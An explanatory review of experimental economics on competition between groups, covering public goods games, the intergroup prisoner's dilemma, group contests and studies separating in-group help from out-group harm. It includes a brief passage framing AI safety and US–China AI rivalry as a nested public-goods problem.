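# Competition between groups and cooperation within them: public-goods experiments and the rivalry between AI blocs

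## Groups in conflict and the problem of free riding

In experiments on competition between groups, researchers divide volunteers into teams, give each person some money, and let everyone decide how much to spend on their own team. The results are relevant to wars, elections and rivalry between firms, because in all of these individuals give up something of their own for an outcome their whole side shares. Psychologists had studied rival groups before these experiments, notably in the summer-camp study that Muzafer Sherif and colleagues published in 1961. Sheremeta (2015), in *Behavior in Group Contests*, traces the games with money and exact payoffs to Amnon Rapoport and Gary Bornstein, who in the late 1980s had players contribute either everything or nothing to their team.

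The central finding of this research is that rivalry can make people cooperate more inside their group while leaving the groups as a whole worse off. Böhm and Rockenbach (2013), in *The Inter-Group Comparison*, treat it as an established result that conflict between groups raises cooperation within them but lowers overall efficiency. De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues (2022), in *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict*, conclude from their review that such conflict is often an unfortunate consequence of people's readiness to cooperate within their own group. Whether the extra cooperation benefits anyone depends largely on what it produces, which is easiest to see by starting with a single group that has no rival.

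### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each member of a group can keep money or pay it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all members, whatever each of them paid in. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, used a typical version: four players, 20 tokens each, and a pool in which every token returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. That 0.4 is the marginal per capita return, which means what one unit paid into the pool returns to each member, the payer included. It equals the multiplier divided by the size of the group, here 1.6/4. If a player pays in *g* tokens and all four together pay in *G*, the player earns

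20 − *g* + 0.4 × *G*

A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it. A player who puts it in the pool gets back only 0.4 and so loses 0.6, but the group as a whole gets 1.6.

| What the other three do | Player keeps all 20 | Player pays in all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each pays in nothing | 20 | 8 |
| Each pays in 10 | 32 | 20 |
| Each pays in 20 | 44 | 32 |

Paying in everything costs the player 12 tokens in every row, so someone who cares only about money will keep everything no matter what the others do. If all four do so, the result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. Each then ends with 20 tokens, although each would have had 32 if all had paid in everything. A player earns the most by keeping everything while the other three pay in everything. This is free riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing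 little or nothing.

Real players start about halfway between contributing everything and contributing nothing, then drift towards free riding. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, pooled 237 published games with 17,940 participants. On average, people first contributed 49% of their money, and the figure then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities, from Boston to Chengdu, and contributions fell in all of them, though the amounts varied. CORE Econ's textbook unit *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* charts their results. Out of $20, city averages ranged from $8 to $14 in the first round and from $1 to $9 in the tenth.

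Researchers disagree about why giving falls. Fischbacher and Gächter asked 140 students in Zurich how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more, and 23% would give nothing whatever the others gave. On average, people only partly matched what others gave, and Fischbacher and Gächter show that this shortfall is enough to lower contributions round by round, even in a group with no committed free riders. Burton-Chellew and West think that many players do not understand the game at first and learn from their own earnings that giving loses them money. To observe such learning, they had people put money into a "black box" without telling them that anyone else was involved. In groups of three with a return of 0.4, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In groups of twelve, where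 other people's contributions obscure the effect of one's own, they ended at just over 50%. Contributions in published public-goods games also fell more slowly in larger groups. Learning cannot fully explain the decline, though, because contributions recovered in James Andreoni's 1988 experiment when the game started afresh, and players had presumably not forgotten what they had learned.

The two sides of this disagreement predict different effects from a rival group. If people give because they expect their fellow members to give, a rival could raise contributions just by changing those expectations. If people mostly respond to their own earnings, a rival should raise contributions only where it changes how much they earn by giving or makes the cost of giving harder to notice.

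### Two groups and three interests

Suppose there is a second group of four with its own pool, and that a token paid into either pool still returns 0.4 to each member of that group but also takes 0.4 from each member of the other. A player still loses a net 0.6 on every token they contribute. Whatever the other group does, each member of a group is still 12 tokens better off if the whole group contributes everything than if it contributes nothing. But if both groups contribute everything, the returns and the losses cancel. All eight players have then given up their 20 tokens and end with nothing, whereas each would have kept 20 if nobody had contributed.

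In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, a game between two groups, contributing costs the individual, helps their own group (the in-group) and harms the other group (the out-group) by the same amount. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup Conflict*, uses games of this kind to distinguish three interests that people lump together when they talk about "cooperation": those of the individual, the group, and everyone in both groups. The individual does best by not contributing, the group does best if all its members contribute, and the two groups together do best if nobody contributes.

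The word "cooperation" therefore becomes ambiguous. A player who keeps the money lets down three teammates but spares four people on the other side, so free riding can end a conflict that loyalty to the group would keep going. Goren and Bornstein (2000), in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, point out that low contributions in this game can mean either that the groups failed to mobilise their members or that they managed to make peace. In earlier experiments where players could not talk to each other, contributions fell slowly towards zero, which is the best outcome for everyone. Goren and Bornstein nevertheless attribute this decline to selfishness. Simulated players who merely repeated whatever had paid them well before produced nearly the same curve, without any understanding between the groups.

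De Dreu and colleagues call the loyal pattern parochial cooperation, meaning cooperation with one's own group that does not extend to outsiders. They distinguish it from behaviour meant to harm outsiders. The distinction matters because a person who wants only to help teammates may still harm outsiders under the rules of the game. Even if rivalry raised contributions, whether it left people better off also depends on what those contributions did to the other side and whether they created anything.

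### What the contributions pay for

Rivalry looks most beneficial in games where contributions create value and also help to win a prize. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, Puurtinen and Mappes (2008) gave each of 192 Finnish students 20 money units a round, put them in groups of four, and doubled whatever they contributed to the group's pool, for a marginal per capita return of 0.5. The students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds with a contest added, in which the experimenters paired groups at random, compared their total earnings, and transferred twice the difference from the poorer group to the richer. The average student earned 251 units over the ten rounds without the contest and 333 over the ten with it. Students would have earned 200 if everyone had kept everything and 400 if everyone had contributed everything, so they went from about a quarter of the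 possible gain to about two thirds. The transfers only moved money between groups, so the whole improvement came from larger contributions.

The payoffs may explain much of the increase in contributions. In the ordinary game, each unit contributed cost its owner 0.5. In the contest, the same unit also earned its owner 0.5 through the transfer, so contributing had no net cost. Because the students did not have to sacrifice anything for their group, their higher contributions are weak evidence that rivalry makes people more willing to do so. Other findings hint at an effect beyond the payoffs. The students reported more anger at members who gave less than they did, by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, although the groups changed every round and everyone was anonymous. Böhm and Rockenbach found that merely letting players compare their group with another, unconnected one raised both contributions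 and overall efficiency. But Puurtinen and Mappes warn against concluding that competition generally makes societies richer, noting that a war without a clear winner can ruin both sides.

In a group contest, groups spend money to win a prize, and the spending itself produces nothing. In the common lottery version, a group that spends more has a better chance of winning, and neither group gets its money back. If nobody spent anything, each group would still have an even chance of the same prize, so every unit spent is a loss for the players as a whole. In equilibrium, self-interested players spend modestly, and all but one member of each group could free ride. But in the experiments that Sheremeta reviews, groups of four spent up to five times the equilibrium amount, with very little free riding.

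Some of that excess has nothing to do with groups, since people also overspend when they compete alone, by a median of 72% across 30 experiments that Sheremeta had examined earlier. *Intergroup conflict and intra-group punishment in an experimental contest game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared contests between groups with contests between individuals. Theory predicts the same spending in both, but the groups spent substantially more, so in this setting a team whose members all contribute leaves everyone with less money.

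The third setting, which economists call nested public goods, lets players contribute to a local pool for their own group or a global pool for all groups. Take two groups of four again, and suppose a token in the local pool returns 0.4 to each of the four members, while a token in the global pool returns 0.3 to each of the eight players. The individual still does best by keeping the token. The group gains 1.6 from a local token and only 1.2 from a global one, so its members would give locally if they could agree among themselves. All eight players together gain 1.6 from the local token and 2.4 from the global one, so giving locally harms nobody but forgoes a larger total benefit. Free riding now occurs at two levels, because a person can leave the giving to teammates and a group can leave the global pool to the other group. De Dreu and colleagues report that even prosocial people, at least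 sometimes, prefer helping their own group to helping both.

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety partly shares this last structure. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that companies and states may invest too little in it, because each bears the cost of its own precautions while the benefits reach everyone, including those who took none. Companies and governments in one country also have reasons to cooperate against another country. In July 2026 the American developer Anthropic called for tighter export controls against Chinese rivals as the US government hardened its own position, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Two months later Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI was working on safety with its two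 main competitors. Both are examples of cooperation within one country, but export controls are meant to hold the other country back, while safety work could protect people in both if its results spread. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes an accelerating race between the two countries to build the most powerful systems, with a risk of catastrophes that could cross borders. Closer cooperation within either country could be used to reduce that risk or to win the race, and the choice would also affect people in the other country.

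## What the payoffs predict when groups compete

The rules of a game determine what each choice earns, so researchers can work out before anyone plays how selfish players would behave. "Selfish" here means that players care only about their own money, understand the rules, and expect everyone else to be the same. Few volunteers fit that description, but researchers need the prediction to tell whether people gave more to their group than the money alone would explain.

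*Team Games as Models of Intergroup Conflicts* (1993) proposes modelling conflict between groups with team games, an idea it takes from Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983). Each player decides separately whether to contribute, and a player's earnings rise with their own team's contributions and fall with the other team's. Older two-player games, such as the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, treat each group as a single person and so leave no room for free riding, while public goods games have free riding but no opposing group. Bornstein later classified team games by how their payoffs set the interests of individuals, groups and everyone together against each other.

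### Elections, strikes and battles

In the intergroup public goods game, the group with more contributors wins a prize that all its members enjoy, including those who gave nothing. In *Solving Public Good Problems in Competition Between Equal and Unequal Size Groups*, Rapoport and Bornstein (1989) used an all-or-nothing prize and had players decide privately whether to contribute. The game resembles an election, where a narrow margin is enough to win and each supporter either votes or stays home. Sheremeta notes that political scientists have used such all-or-nothing choices to study voting.

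Suppose two groups of three compete, contributing costs 5, and each member of the winning group receives 20, or 10 if the groups tie. A player gains by contributing only if it turns a defeat into a tie or a tie into a victory, since either change brings that player 10. If nobody contributes, the groups tie, and any player could gain by contributing alone. If all six contribute, the groups also tie, but a player who drops out saves 5 and loses 10. Everyone contributing is the only equilibrium in which players do not choose at random, and it leaves each of them 5 worse off than if nobody had contributed. If contributing cost more than 10, no selfish player would contribute.

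The intergroup game of chicken is about threats. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, proposed it as a model of military conflicts and industrial disputes in which both sides suffer a disaster, such as a war or a strike, if neither yields. A group wins if it competes while the other yields, and its members share the gains. The version of the paper published in 1997 gives territory and higher wages as examples of these gains.

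Suppose each player earns 10 if both groups yield, 14 if only their own group competes, 4 if only the other group competes, and nothing if both do. A group that acts as one person does best by doing the opposite of its rival. There are therefore two stable outcomes in which one group competes and the other yields, and each group prefers the one where it competes. There is also an equilibrium in which neither group can predict the other's choice and each competes at random half the time, so both compete in a quarter of their encounters. The members of each group face a similar problem, because each would like a teammate to bear the cost of competing.

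The intergroup prisoner's dilemma fits conflicts in which every bit of effort counts, because earnings depend on the difference between the two groups' contributions. Goren and Bornstein illustrate the problem inside each group with an observation by the psychologist Robyn Dawes about soldiers in a large battle. Each soldier may be safer taking no risks, whatever his comrades do, but if all of them reason this way, they all end up worse off in a rout.

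### The intergroup prisoner's dilemma in numbers

Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv, in experiments they published in 2008, used two groups of three and gave each player ten tokens. A token is worth 2 units to a player who keeps it. A token given to the group's pool adds 1 unit to the earnings of each in-group member, the giver included, and takes 1 unit from each out-group member. If a player gives *g* tokens, the player's group gives *G* in total and the other group gives *H*, the player earns

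2 × (10 − *g*) + *G* − *H*

A player earns 2 units by keeping a token and 1 unit by giving it, so a selfish player gives nothing, whatever the other five players do. For example, if two teammates give all their tokens and the other group gives nothing, the third member earns 30 units by giving all ten tokens and 40 by keeping them.

The group gives up 2 units when a member contributes the same token, and it gains 3. Each member therefore earns 10 more units when the whole group gives everything than when it gives nothing, again whatever the other side does. Across all six players, the 3 units the in-group gains cancel the 3 the out-group loses, and the 2 units the owner could have kept are lost, so the six earn the most in total when nobody gives.

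| Earnings of each player | Other group gives nothing | Other group gives everything |
|---|---|---|
| Own group gives nothing | 20 | −10 |
| Own group gives everything | 30 | 0 |

These four numbers form an ordinary prisoner's dilemma between the groups. It is hard to escape because a group that expects its rival to hold back can gain 10 per member by attacking, and a group that expects an attack can save 10 per member by fighting back. Bornstein and Gilula (2003) call these motives greed and fear, and studied games that have only one of them. In chicken, the only motive to compete is greed. With the numbers above, a group earns 14 instead of 10 by competing against a group that yields, but 0 instead of 4 by fighting back. In a game of assurance, the only motive is fear, because a group gains by resisting an attack but not by starting one. A believable promise of peace could be enough to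 end that kind of conflict, but not an intergroup prisoner's dilemma, because a group that believed the promise could still gain by attacking.

Goren and Bornstein point out that a group has two reasonable strategies if it meets the same rival repeatedly and both groups can get their members to act together. It can give everything in every round, which guarantees each member at least 0. Or it can hold back for as long as its rival does, which earns each member 20 a round if the rival also holds back but risks −10 in a round when it does not. Both strategies are equilibria between groups that act as single players. Under either one, each member still earns more in any given round by keeping the tokens. This makes holding back easier to carry out, because members who keep their tokens are also doing what is best for themselves and the group does not have to overcome free riding.

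### How much selfish groups spend on a contest

In a group contest, spending changes only who gets the prize. Abbink and colleagues used a version in which every member of the winning group receives 1,000, however many members there are. A player who starts with *E* and spends *x* can expect to earn

*E* + 1000 × *X*/(*X* + *Y*) − *x*

where *X* is the total that the player's own group spends, including *x*, and *Y* is the other group's total. The fraction is the group's chance of winning.

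One more unit costs the player 1 and raises that chance by about *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)². A selfish player keeps spending while 1000 × *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)² exceeds 1 and stops when it equals 1. Players in the other group follow the same rule with *X* and *Y* swapped, and both conditions can hold only if *X* = *Y*. The condition then becomes 1000/(4*X*) = 1, so each group spends 250.

Group size does not affect the total a group spends in equilibrium, so a group of four and a group of forty would both spend 250. Each player compares a personal cost with a personal prize of 1,000, and once the group's total reaches 250, no member gains by adding more. The equilibrium does not determine how members split that total. Four members could each spend 62.5, or one could spend the full 250. But if members value the prize differently, Rusch (2023) reports in *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict* the theoretical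 result that only the member who values it most will fight, while the rest free ride.

Group size does matter if the winners divide a fixed prize. If a group of two competes with a group of four for a total of 1,000, winning is worth 500 to each member of the small group and 250 to each member of the large one. By the same calculation, the small group spends about 111 and the large group about 56, which gives the small group a two-thirds chance of winning. Economists call this the group size paradox. But in the experiments that Sheremeta reviews, larger groups were more likely to win.

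With two groups of four and an undivided prize of 1,000 for each member of the winning group, each player could expect *E* + 500 if nobody spent anything. That outcome is not stable, because a player who spends a single unit when nobody else does turns an even chance into a certain win and raises their expected prize by 500. In equilibrium, players expect *E* + 437.5 on average.

Players would do worse if both groups were loyal than if everyone were selfish. If the four members of each group acted as one, they would value the prize at 4,000, and each group would spend 1,000 instead of 250. Every player would then expect only *E* + 250. Free riding saves the players three quarters of what they would spend if both groups were united. The highest spending in Sheremeta's review, five times the equilibrium amount, is more than even complete unity would explain.

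Outside the laboratory, groups could avoid the waste by agreeing in advance how to share the prize. Rusch writes that they might fail because they misjudge what they would lose and gain by fighting, cannot hold each other to a deal, or want something they cannot divide, such as the choice of an exclusive state religion. The basic contest game has no bargaining stage, so its players can avoid the waste only by holding back contributions.

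The theory also predicts how a group will respond to a rival that spends too much. If the rival spends a total of *Y*, selfish players bring their own group's total to √(1000*Y*) − *Y*. That is 250 if the rival spends 250, 160 if it spends 640, and nothing if it spends 1,000. A stronger opponent makes fighting less worthwhile, which Rusch calls the discouragement effect and finds in many models of conflict. Selfish groups would therefore not keep raising their spending in response to each other. If groups in experiments do, the prize alone cannot explain it.

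Peer punishment should make no difference to selfish players. Suppose that after each round members can see what their teammates spent and pay to reduce a teammate's earnings. In the last round, punishing someone costs money and can no longer change anyone's spending, so a selfish player will not do it. Teammates foresee this and ignore the threat. Players then have no reason to punish in the round before either, because doing so won't affect the last round. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each group still spends 250.

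### When a prize makes contributing worthwhile

Spending is not always wasteful. In a productive public goods game with a prize, a contribution earns its owner the marginal per capita return and also improves the group's chance of winning. For a small contribution, a selfish player gives another unit if

marginal per capita return + prize per member × increase in the chance of winning > 1

*Egalitarian vs. Proportional Profit Sharing Rules in Multi-Level Collective Action Problems* (Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport, 2001) uses a game in which this condition holds at first and then fails. Two groups of four competed, each player received 50 tokens a round, and the marginal per capita return was 0.5. A group's chance of winning equalled its share of all contributions, and each member of the winning group received 52 from a prize of 208.

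If every player gives 5 tokens, each group gives 20. One more token then raises its group's chance of winning by 20/40², or 1.25 percentage points, which is worth 0.65 tokens to the giver. With the 0.5 from the pool, the token returns 1.15, so the player gains by giving it. If every player gives 10 tokens, one more raises the chance of winning by only 0.625 percentage points. The return falls to 0.825, so the player does better to keep the token. The return is exactly 1 when every player gives 6.5 tokens, which is the equilibrium, compared with zero if there were no prize.

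Here, competition with a rival group helps somewhat. A token in the pool is worth 2 to the group and takes nothing out of the prize, so the eight players together do best by giving everything. Each would then expect 126 tokens, including the prize, against 76 if nobody gave and 82.5 at the equilibrium. Selfish players would therefore realise only 13% of the possible gain. If winners instead received shares of the prize in proportion to what they gave, equilibrium giving would be much higher, at 45.5 tokens each.

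In Puurtinen and Mappes's contest, contributing had no net cost and the transfer was twice the difference in earnings. A transfer of three times the difference would have raised the left-hand side of the condition from 1 to 1.25, making it best for each player, as well as for the group, to give everything.

The condition can also fail by a wide margin. Jordan, Jordan and Rand (2017), in *No unique effect of intergroup competition on cooperation*, put people in groups of ten, gave each 30 units, and doubled whatever they contributed, for a marginal per capita return of 0.2. Each member of the group that gave more won 10 units. Someone who gives all 30 gets 6 back from the pool and loses 24, so the prize would not cover the loss even if that contribution alone decided the winner. Contributions came in steps of 5, so a selfish player could never gain by giving more than 10, and would give 10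 only with a good chance of deciding the winner. Jordan and colleagues also point out that the incentive comes from having to pass a threshold. A fixed target could create the same incentive without a rival, so it is risky to credit competition itself for any increase in giving.

When prizes depend on rank, the prediction can be a range of contributions rather than a single amount. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Collective Choice* (Markussen, Reuben and Tyran, 2012), three groups of three competed. Each player had 30 points, and each point contributed returned 0.5 to every member of the group. Members of the group that gave most gained 10 points each, and members of the group that gave least lost 10. If nobody gives anything, a player can contribute one point, lose half of it, and win 10 by putting the group first. If everyone gives all 30, a player who gives nothing saves 15 and loses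 only 10. No fixed set of contributions is stable, so selfish players would vary what they give unpredictably. If all players behaved alike in equilibrium, they could give at most 20 on average, since a player who averaged more would save over 10 by giving nothing. Full contribution would become an equilibrium if the transfer were at least 15.

### The benchmark for the experiments

The table compares what selfish individuals would do, what united groups would do, and what would be best for everyone. It uses the numbers from the examples above, with groups of four in the contest.

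| Game | Selfish individuals | Two united groups | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergroup public goods game | All contribute | All contribute | Nobody contributes |
| Intergroup prisoner's dilemma, played once | Nobody gives | All give everything | Nobody gives |
| Intergroup chicken | No single prediction | One competes and the other yields, or both take chances | Both yield |
| Group contest | 250 per group | 1,000 per group | Nothing |
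| Productive game with a prize of 208, shared equally | 6.5 of 50 tokens each | All 50 tokens each | All 50 tokens each |

Whether a contribution exceeds what selfishness predicts therefore depends on the game. Giving 5 of 50 tokens falls below the prediction in Gunnthorsdottir and Rapoport's game, but even one token exceeds it in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma. Contributions above the prediction could reflect confusion, enjoyment of winning, or feelings about either group. Chowdhury (2025) notes in *In-Group Versus Out-Group Preferences in Intergroup Conflict* that emotions as well as incentives can influence effort in a group contest. Contributions in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma cannot distinguish affection for teammates from hostility to the other side.

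## Helping one's own group or hurting the other

A rival can make people give more to their own group even when giving costs them the same amount. Gary Bornstein and Meyrav Ben-Yossef found this in a 1994 experiment with 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Dengler and Mahl describe the design in *Experimentvorstellung*. Thirty of the students played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma in teams of three, and each had 5 shekels to keep or contribute. A contribution earned every member of the team 3 shekels, including the contributor, and took 3 from every member of the other team. The contributor therefore had a net loss of 2 shekels. The other 60 students faced the same kind of dilemma in groups with no opponents, half of them for higher payoffs and half for lower.

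Students who faced a rival contributed, on average, 1.8 times as often as those in the single-group game with lower payoffs and 2.3 times as often as those in the one with higher payoffs. The personal cost of contributing was the same, so money does not explain the gap. Students who faced a rival also expected more contributions from their teammates, and some may have contributed for that reason alone. Dengler and Mahl suggest that the students also identified with their team and wanted to outdo the other one. Bornstein and Erev (1994), in *The Enhancing Effect of Intergroup Competition on Group Performance*, review an experiment that traced at least part of such increases to motivation rather than to the structure of the payoffs.

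The difference disappeared when people played for longer. *Experimental study of repeated team-games* (Bornstein, Winter and Goren, 1996) compared the two kinds of game over 40 rounds. Players again gave more at first when they had a rival, but contributions fell over time. The researchers inferred that players were learning how the game worked and adjusting to it. *The Effect of Repeated Play in the IPG and IPD Team Games* (Bornstein, Erev and Goren, 1994) had found little support for the alternative explanation that players were responding to what others had done in earlier rounds.

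On this account, rivalry raises contributions mainly among people who have not yet learned from experience what contributing costs them. But learning from their earnings does not explain why players with a rival contributed more at the start.

### A pool that harms nobody

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, every gain for one team is an equal loss for the other, so researchers cannot tell from contributions whether players want to help teammates or hurt opponents. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv separated these motives in 2008 by adding a second pool. In their maximizing-difference version, a token costs its owner the same in either pool and brings teammates the same benefit, but only one of the pools also takes money from the other group. Someone who just wants to help teammates can do so without hurting anyone. A player who chooses the harmful pool probably wants to hurt the other group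 or get further ahead of it, unless the player has misunderstood the rules. A decision to keep the money is also easier to interpret, because helping the team no longer requires hurting outsiders.

The experiment involved 240 men. Some had only the harmful pool and others had both, and some could talk with their teammates before deciding. Without discussion, players with both pools put 47% of their tokens into the harmless one and less than 6% into the harmful one. Players with only the harmful pool earned 65% of the maximum possible total, which means they gave about a third of their tokens. Adding the harmless pool therefore both diverted contributions from the harmful one and raised overall giving from about a third of all tokens to just over half. Some of the men who kept their tokens when they could help their own group only by harming the other were probably not free riding.

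Discussion had opposite effects on earnings in the two games. Where both pools were available, contributions to the harmless pool rose to 68% and contributions to the harmful pool fell to 4%. Where players had only the harmful pool, discussion cut their total earnings from 65% to 32% of the maximum. Each player had ten tokens worth 2 units apiece, so the percentages imply roughly these average earnings in units:

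| Pools available | Without discussion | After discussion | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful pool only | 13 | 6.4 | 20 |
| Both pools | 23.5 | 26 | 30 |

Talking with teammates made people more generous to their group in both games, but whether this did any damage depended on which pools they could give to. Players who could give only to the harmful pool halved everyone's earnings, although most players with a choice showed no wish to hurt the other group. Halevy and colleagues concluded that groups could resolve conflicts by directing members' altruism towards causes inside the group.

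That advice assumes that a harmless cause is available and worth as much to the group as fighting. In the experiment, the two pools paid teammates the same, so players could spare the other group without reducing their teammates' earnings. If the harmful pool had paid more, players would have had to choose between earning more for their teammates and sparing the other group, and we can't tell from the results how many would still have held back.

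### Football fans and party supporters

Strangers in a laboratory have little reason to hate each other, so Halevy, Bornstein and Ori Weisel tried to create one in a repeated version of the experiment, published in 2012. For a number of rounds, some players had only the harmful pool, which gave the groups a history of conflict. Once the harmless pool became available, players still made little use of the harmful one, as Weisel and Böhm report in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups* (2015). In the 2008 and 2012 experiments, players put only about 4% to 6% of what they had into the harmful pool.

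Weisel and Böhm then studied groups with real rivalries. They recruited 395 fans of four German football clubs online and told each one that two fellow supporters were on the same team. A fan could keep €40 or give €20 to each member of the team, including themselves. The opponents were fans of the same club, of a club with no special rivalry, or of a historic rival, such as Schalke 04 for supporters of Borussia Dortmund. Weisel and Böhm paid only six randomly chosen fans for their decisions, so the €40 was worth about 60 cents on average to each participant, which may have made giving easier.

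When only the harmful pool was available, 58% of fans contributed. With both pools, 56% chose the harmless one and 23% the harmful one. That is far more harm than in the laboratory, but hatred of a rival club does not seem to be the reason. Fans chose the harmful pool just as often when the rivalry was weak as when it was strong, and even when the "rivals" supported the same club.

Rivalry did matter when fans could hurt the other side by refusing to help it. Weisel and Böhm devised a version in which both pools gave each teammate €20, and one also gave each opponent €20 at no extra cost to anyone. Overall, 35% of fans chose the pool that left the opponents out, compared with 60% of those who faced their club's historic rival.

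A second study, with 1,550 students who supported German political parties, had similar results. Only 36% contributed when they had to harm the other group to help their own, compared with 68% in the games with two pools. Between mainstream parties, greater enmity made students less willing to help the other side but did not make them significantly more willing to harm it. The exception was the far-right National Democratic Party, because supporters of the mainstream parties saw its moral convictions as opposed to their own. When students faced its supporters, about half of those who contributed chose to harm them. When students could help these opponents for free, 85% of those who contributed declined.

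People are therefore most willing to do harm when they think the other group is morally wrong, and even then many avoid it. They are much more willing to refuse help. Weisel and Böhm suggest that people may judge harm they cause more severely than harm they allow, and that helping an enemy may lower a person's standing. The difference matters less to the people on the other side, because they end up with €20 less than they could have had whether they are harmed or refused help.

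### Loyalty, hostility and threat

These results bear on the sociologist William Graham Sumner's 1906 theory that people formed groups to compete for scarce resources, and that loyalty within a group went together with hostility towards outsiders. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues instead that people become attached to their groups whether or not there is a conflict, and that loyalty turns into hatred only under certain conditions.

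Some evolutionary researchers have revived the connection under the name parochial altruism. In their models, willingness to sacrifice for one's group and willingness to attack other groups evolved together because each made the other more useful. This goes further than parochial cooperation, which requires no wish to harm anyone.

Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012), in *Parochial altruism in inter-group conflicts*, conclude that the students in their experiment were both kind to their own group and hostile to the other. They first had 128 students in Barcelona play a two-person prisoner's dilemma to identify those willing to give up money for a partner. About half were willing, most of them only if the partner cooperated too. The students then played 20 rounds of a contest in which two groups of four competed for a prize of 2,000, which the winners shared. Students who had been cooperative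 in the first game spent more on the contest than selfish ones. A united group that cared only about its own earnings would have spent 500 a round, and one that wanted the largest possible lead over its rival would have spent 1,000. Actual spending started close to 1,000 per group and fell towards 500.

The contest had no harmless pool, however, so students could help their teammates only by spending against the other group. Cooperative students might therefore have spent more without any hostility. The spending above 500 is harder to explain this way, but people also overspend in contests where they compete alone. In a second version, where players could punish their teammates, cooperative students again spent more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

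Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues (2023), in *Parochial reciprocity*, tested the theory in a game that did have a harmless pool. The 973 participants, all supporters of the US Democratic Party, played in groups of three against three Republicans. Each had 100 units to keep or divide between a harmless and a harmful pool. The day before, the researchers had measured how much each participant would give up for a fellow Democrat and for a Republican. Before the decision, they also asked what participants expected people on both sides to do. Participants then learned that there was a 50% chance that the Republicans' attempts to harm them would have no effect. They made one decision for that case and one for the case where the attempts would work.

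On average, participants kept 44 units, put 36 into the harmless pool and used 19 to harm the Republicans. Those who cared more about fellow Democrats were no more likely to do harm, and they tended to care more about Republicans as well. Both findings contradict parochial altruism. The Republicans' ability to do harm mattered more, as participants used 22 units to harm them when the threat was real and 17 when it was not. Participants who expected more harm from the Republicans also did more harm to them, but this link was clear only when the threat was real.

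Columbus and colleagues call this behaviour parochial reciprocity, which means retaliating against actual or expected harm to one's group. Retaliation could not protect anyone in this game, because neither side could react to the other's choice and the groups never met again. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people retaliate because a reputation for toughness can deter attacks in real life, and groups may reward members who help build one. Groups may also discourage attacks that endanger everyone. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, people were reluctant to live with the fiercest warriors because they feared return raids.

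The fear of attack explains only part of the harm, though. Participants still spent 17 units on harming Republicans who could do nothing to them. In an earlier experiment by Robert Böhm and others, harm had virtually disappeared when the other group had no decision to make. The Republicans in the newer experiment could still show ill will, even if it had no effect, and some Democrats may have been responding to that. Expectations about fellow Democrats also mattered more than expectations about Republicans. Columbus and colleagues estimate that a participant who expected little harm from teammates would spend about 13 units on harm, compared with 27 for one who expected a lot. This could be conformity, but people who had already decided to do harm may have assumed that others would do the same. Together, the preferences and expectations that Columbus and colleagues measured explained only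 about a fifth of the differences between people.

Surveys can make political hostility look worse than it does in these games, since people may say they hate a group without being willing to hurt its members. Harvard Magazine's *Why Do Groups Hate?* describes a 2020 poll analysis by the psychologist Mina Cikara and others, which found that Americans hated their political opponents more than they liked their own side. The Democrats in the experiment valued Republicans' earnings less than those of fellow Democrats, but on average would still give up some money to help a Republican.

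Threat seems to matter outside politics too. The University of Kent's *Hostility towards rival football fans is influenced by age, gender and feelings of threat* (2022) reports that it is one of the influences on how hostile fans are to their rivals. Harvey Whitehouse, the senior researcher on that study, says the intense bonds that make some people willing to fight and die for a group can also lead them to act peacefully for the public good.

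### How rival groups make peace

If people attack partly because they expect an attack, groups should be able to reduce conflict by changing what they expect from each other. Goren and Bornstein observed this in an experiment in which 20 pairs of three-person teams played the intergroup prisoner's dilemma for 60 rounds. In half of the pairs, teammates could talk among themselves before every round, but never to the other team. These players contributed 63% of the time on average, compared with 25% for players who could not talk.

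The pairs behind that average had very different outcomes. In four of the ten pairs that could talk, both teams eventually stopped contributing, and three of these pairs earned the maximum possible in the second half of the game. In three other pairs, nearly everyone came to contribute, and the players earned little or nothing above the minimum. The last three pairs fell in between.

In the teams that made peace, members contributed only 4% of the time after a round in which the other team had contributed nothing, but 86% of the time after a round in which it had made even one contribution. A team could offer peace by going from three contributors to none in a single round, but smaller reductions did not lead to a lasting peace. Goren and Bornstein suggest that opponents could mistake a small reduction for free riding by one member. A team that seems to be falling apart is a tempting target,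 so opponents have more reason to make peace with one that can clearly still fight back.

Unity within each team may therefore have helped the teams cooperate with each other. Players in the peaceful pairs never expressed distrust of their own teammates, although they made competitive remarks about the other team about as often as other players did. But unity also made the conflict in the three most competitive pairs as costly as it could be. Ten pairs are too few to estimate how often united groups would choose peace.

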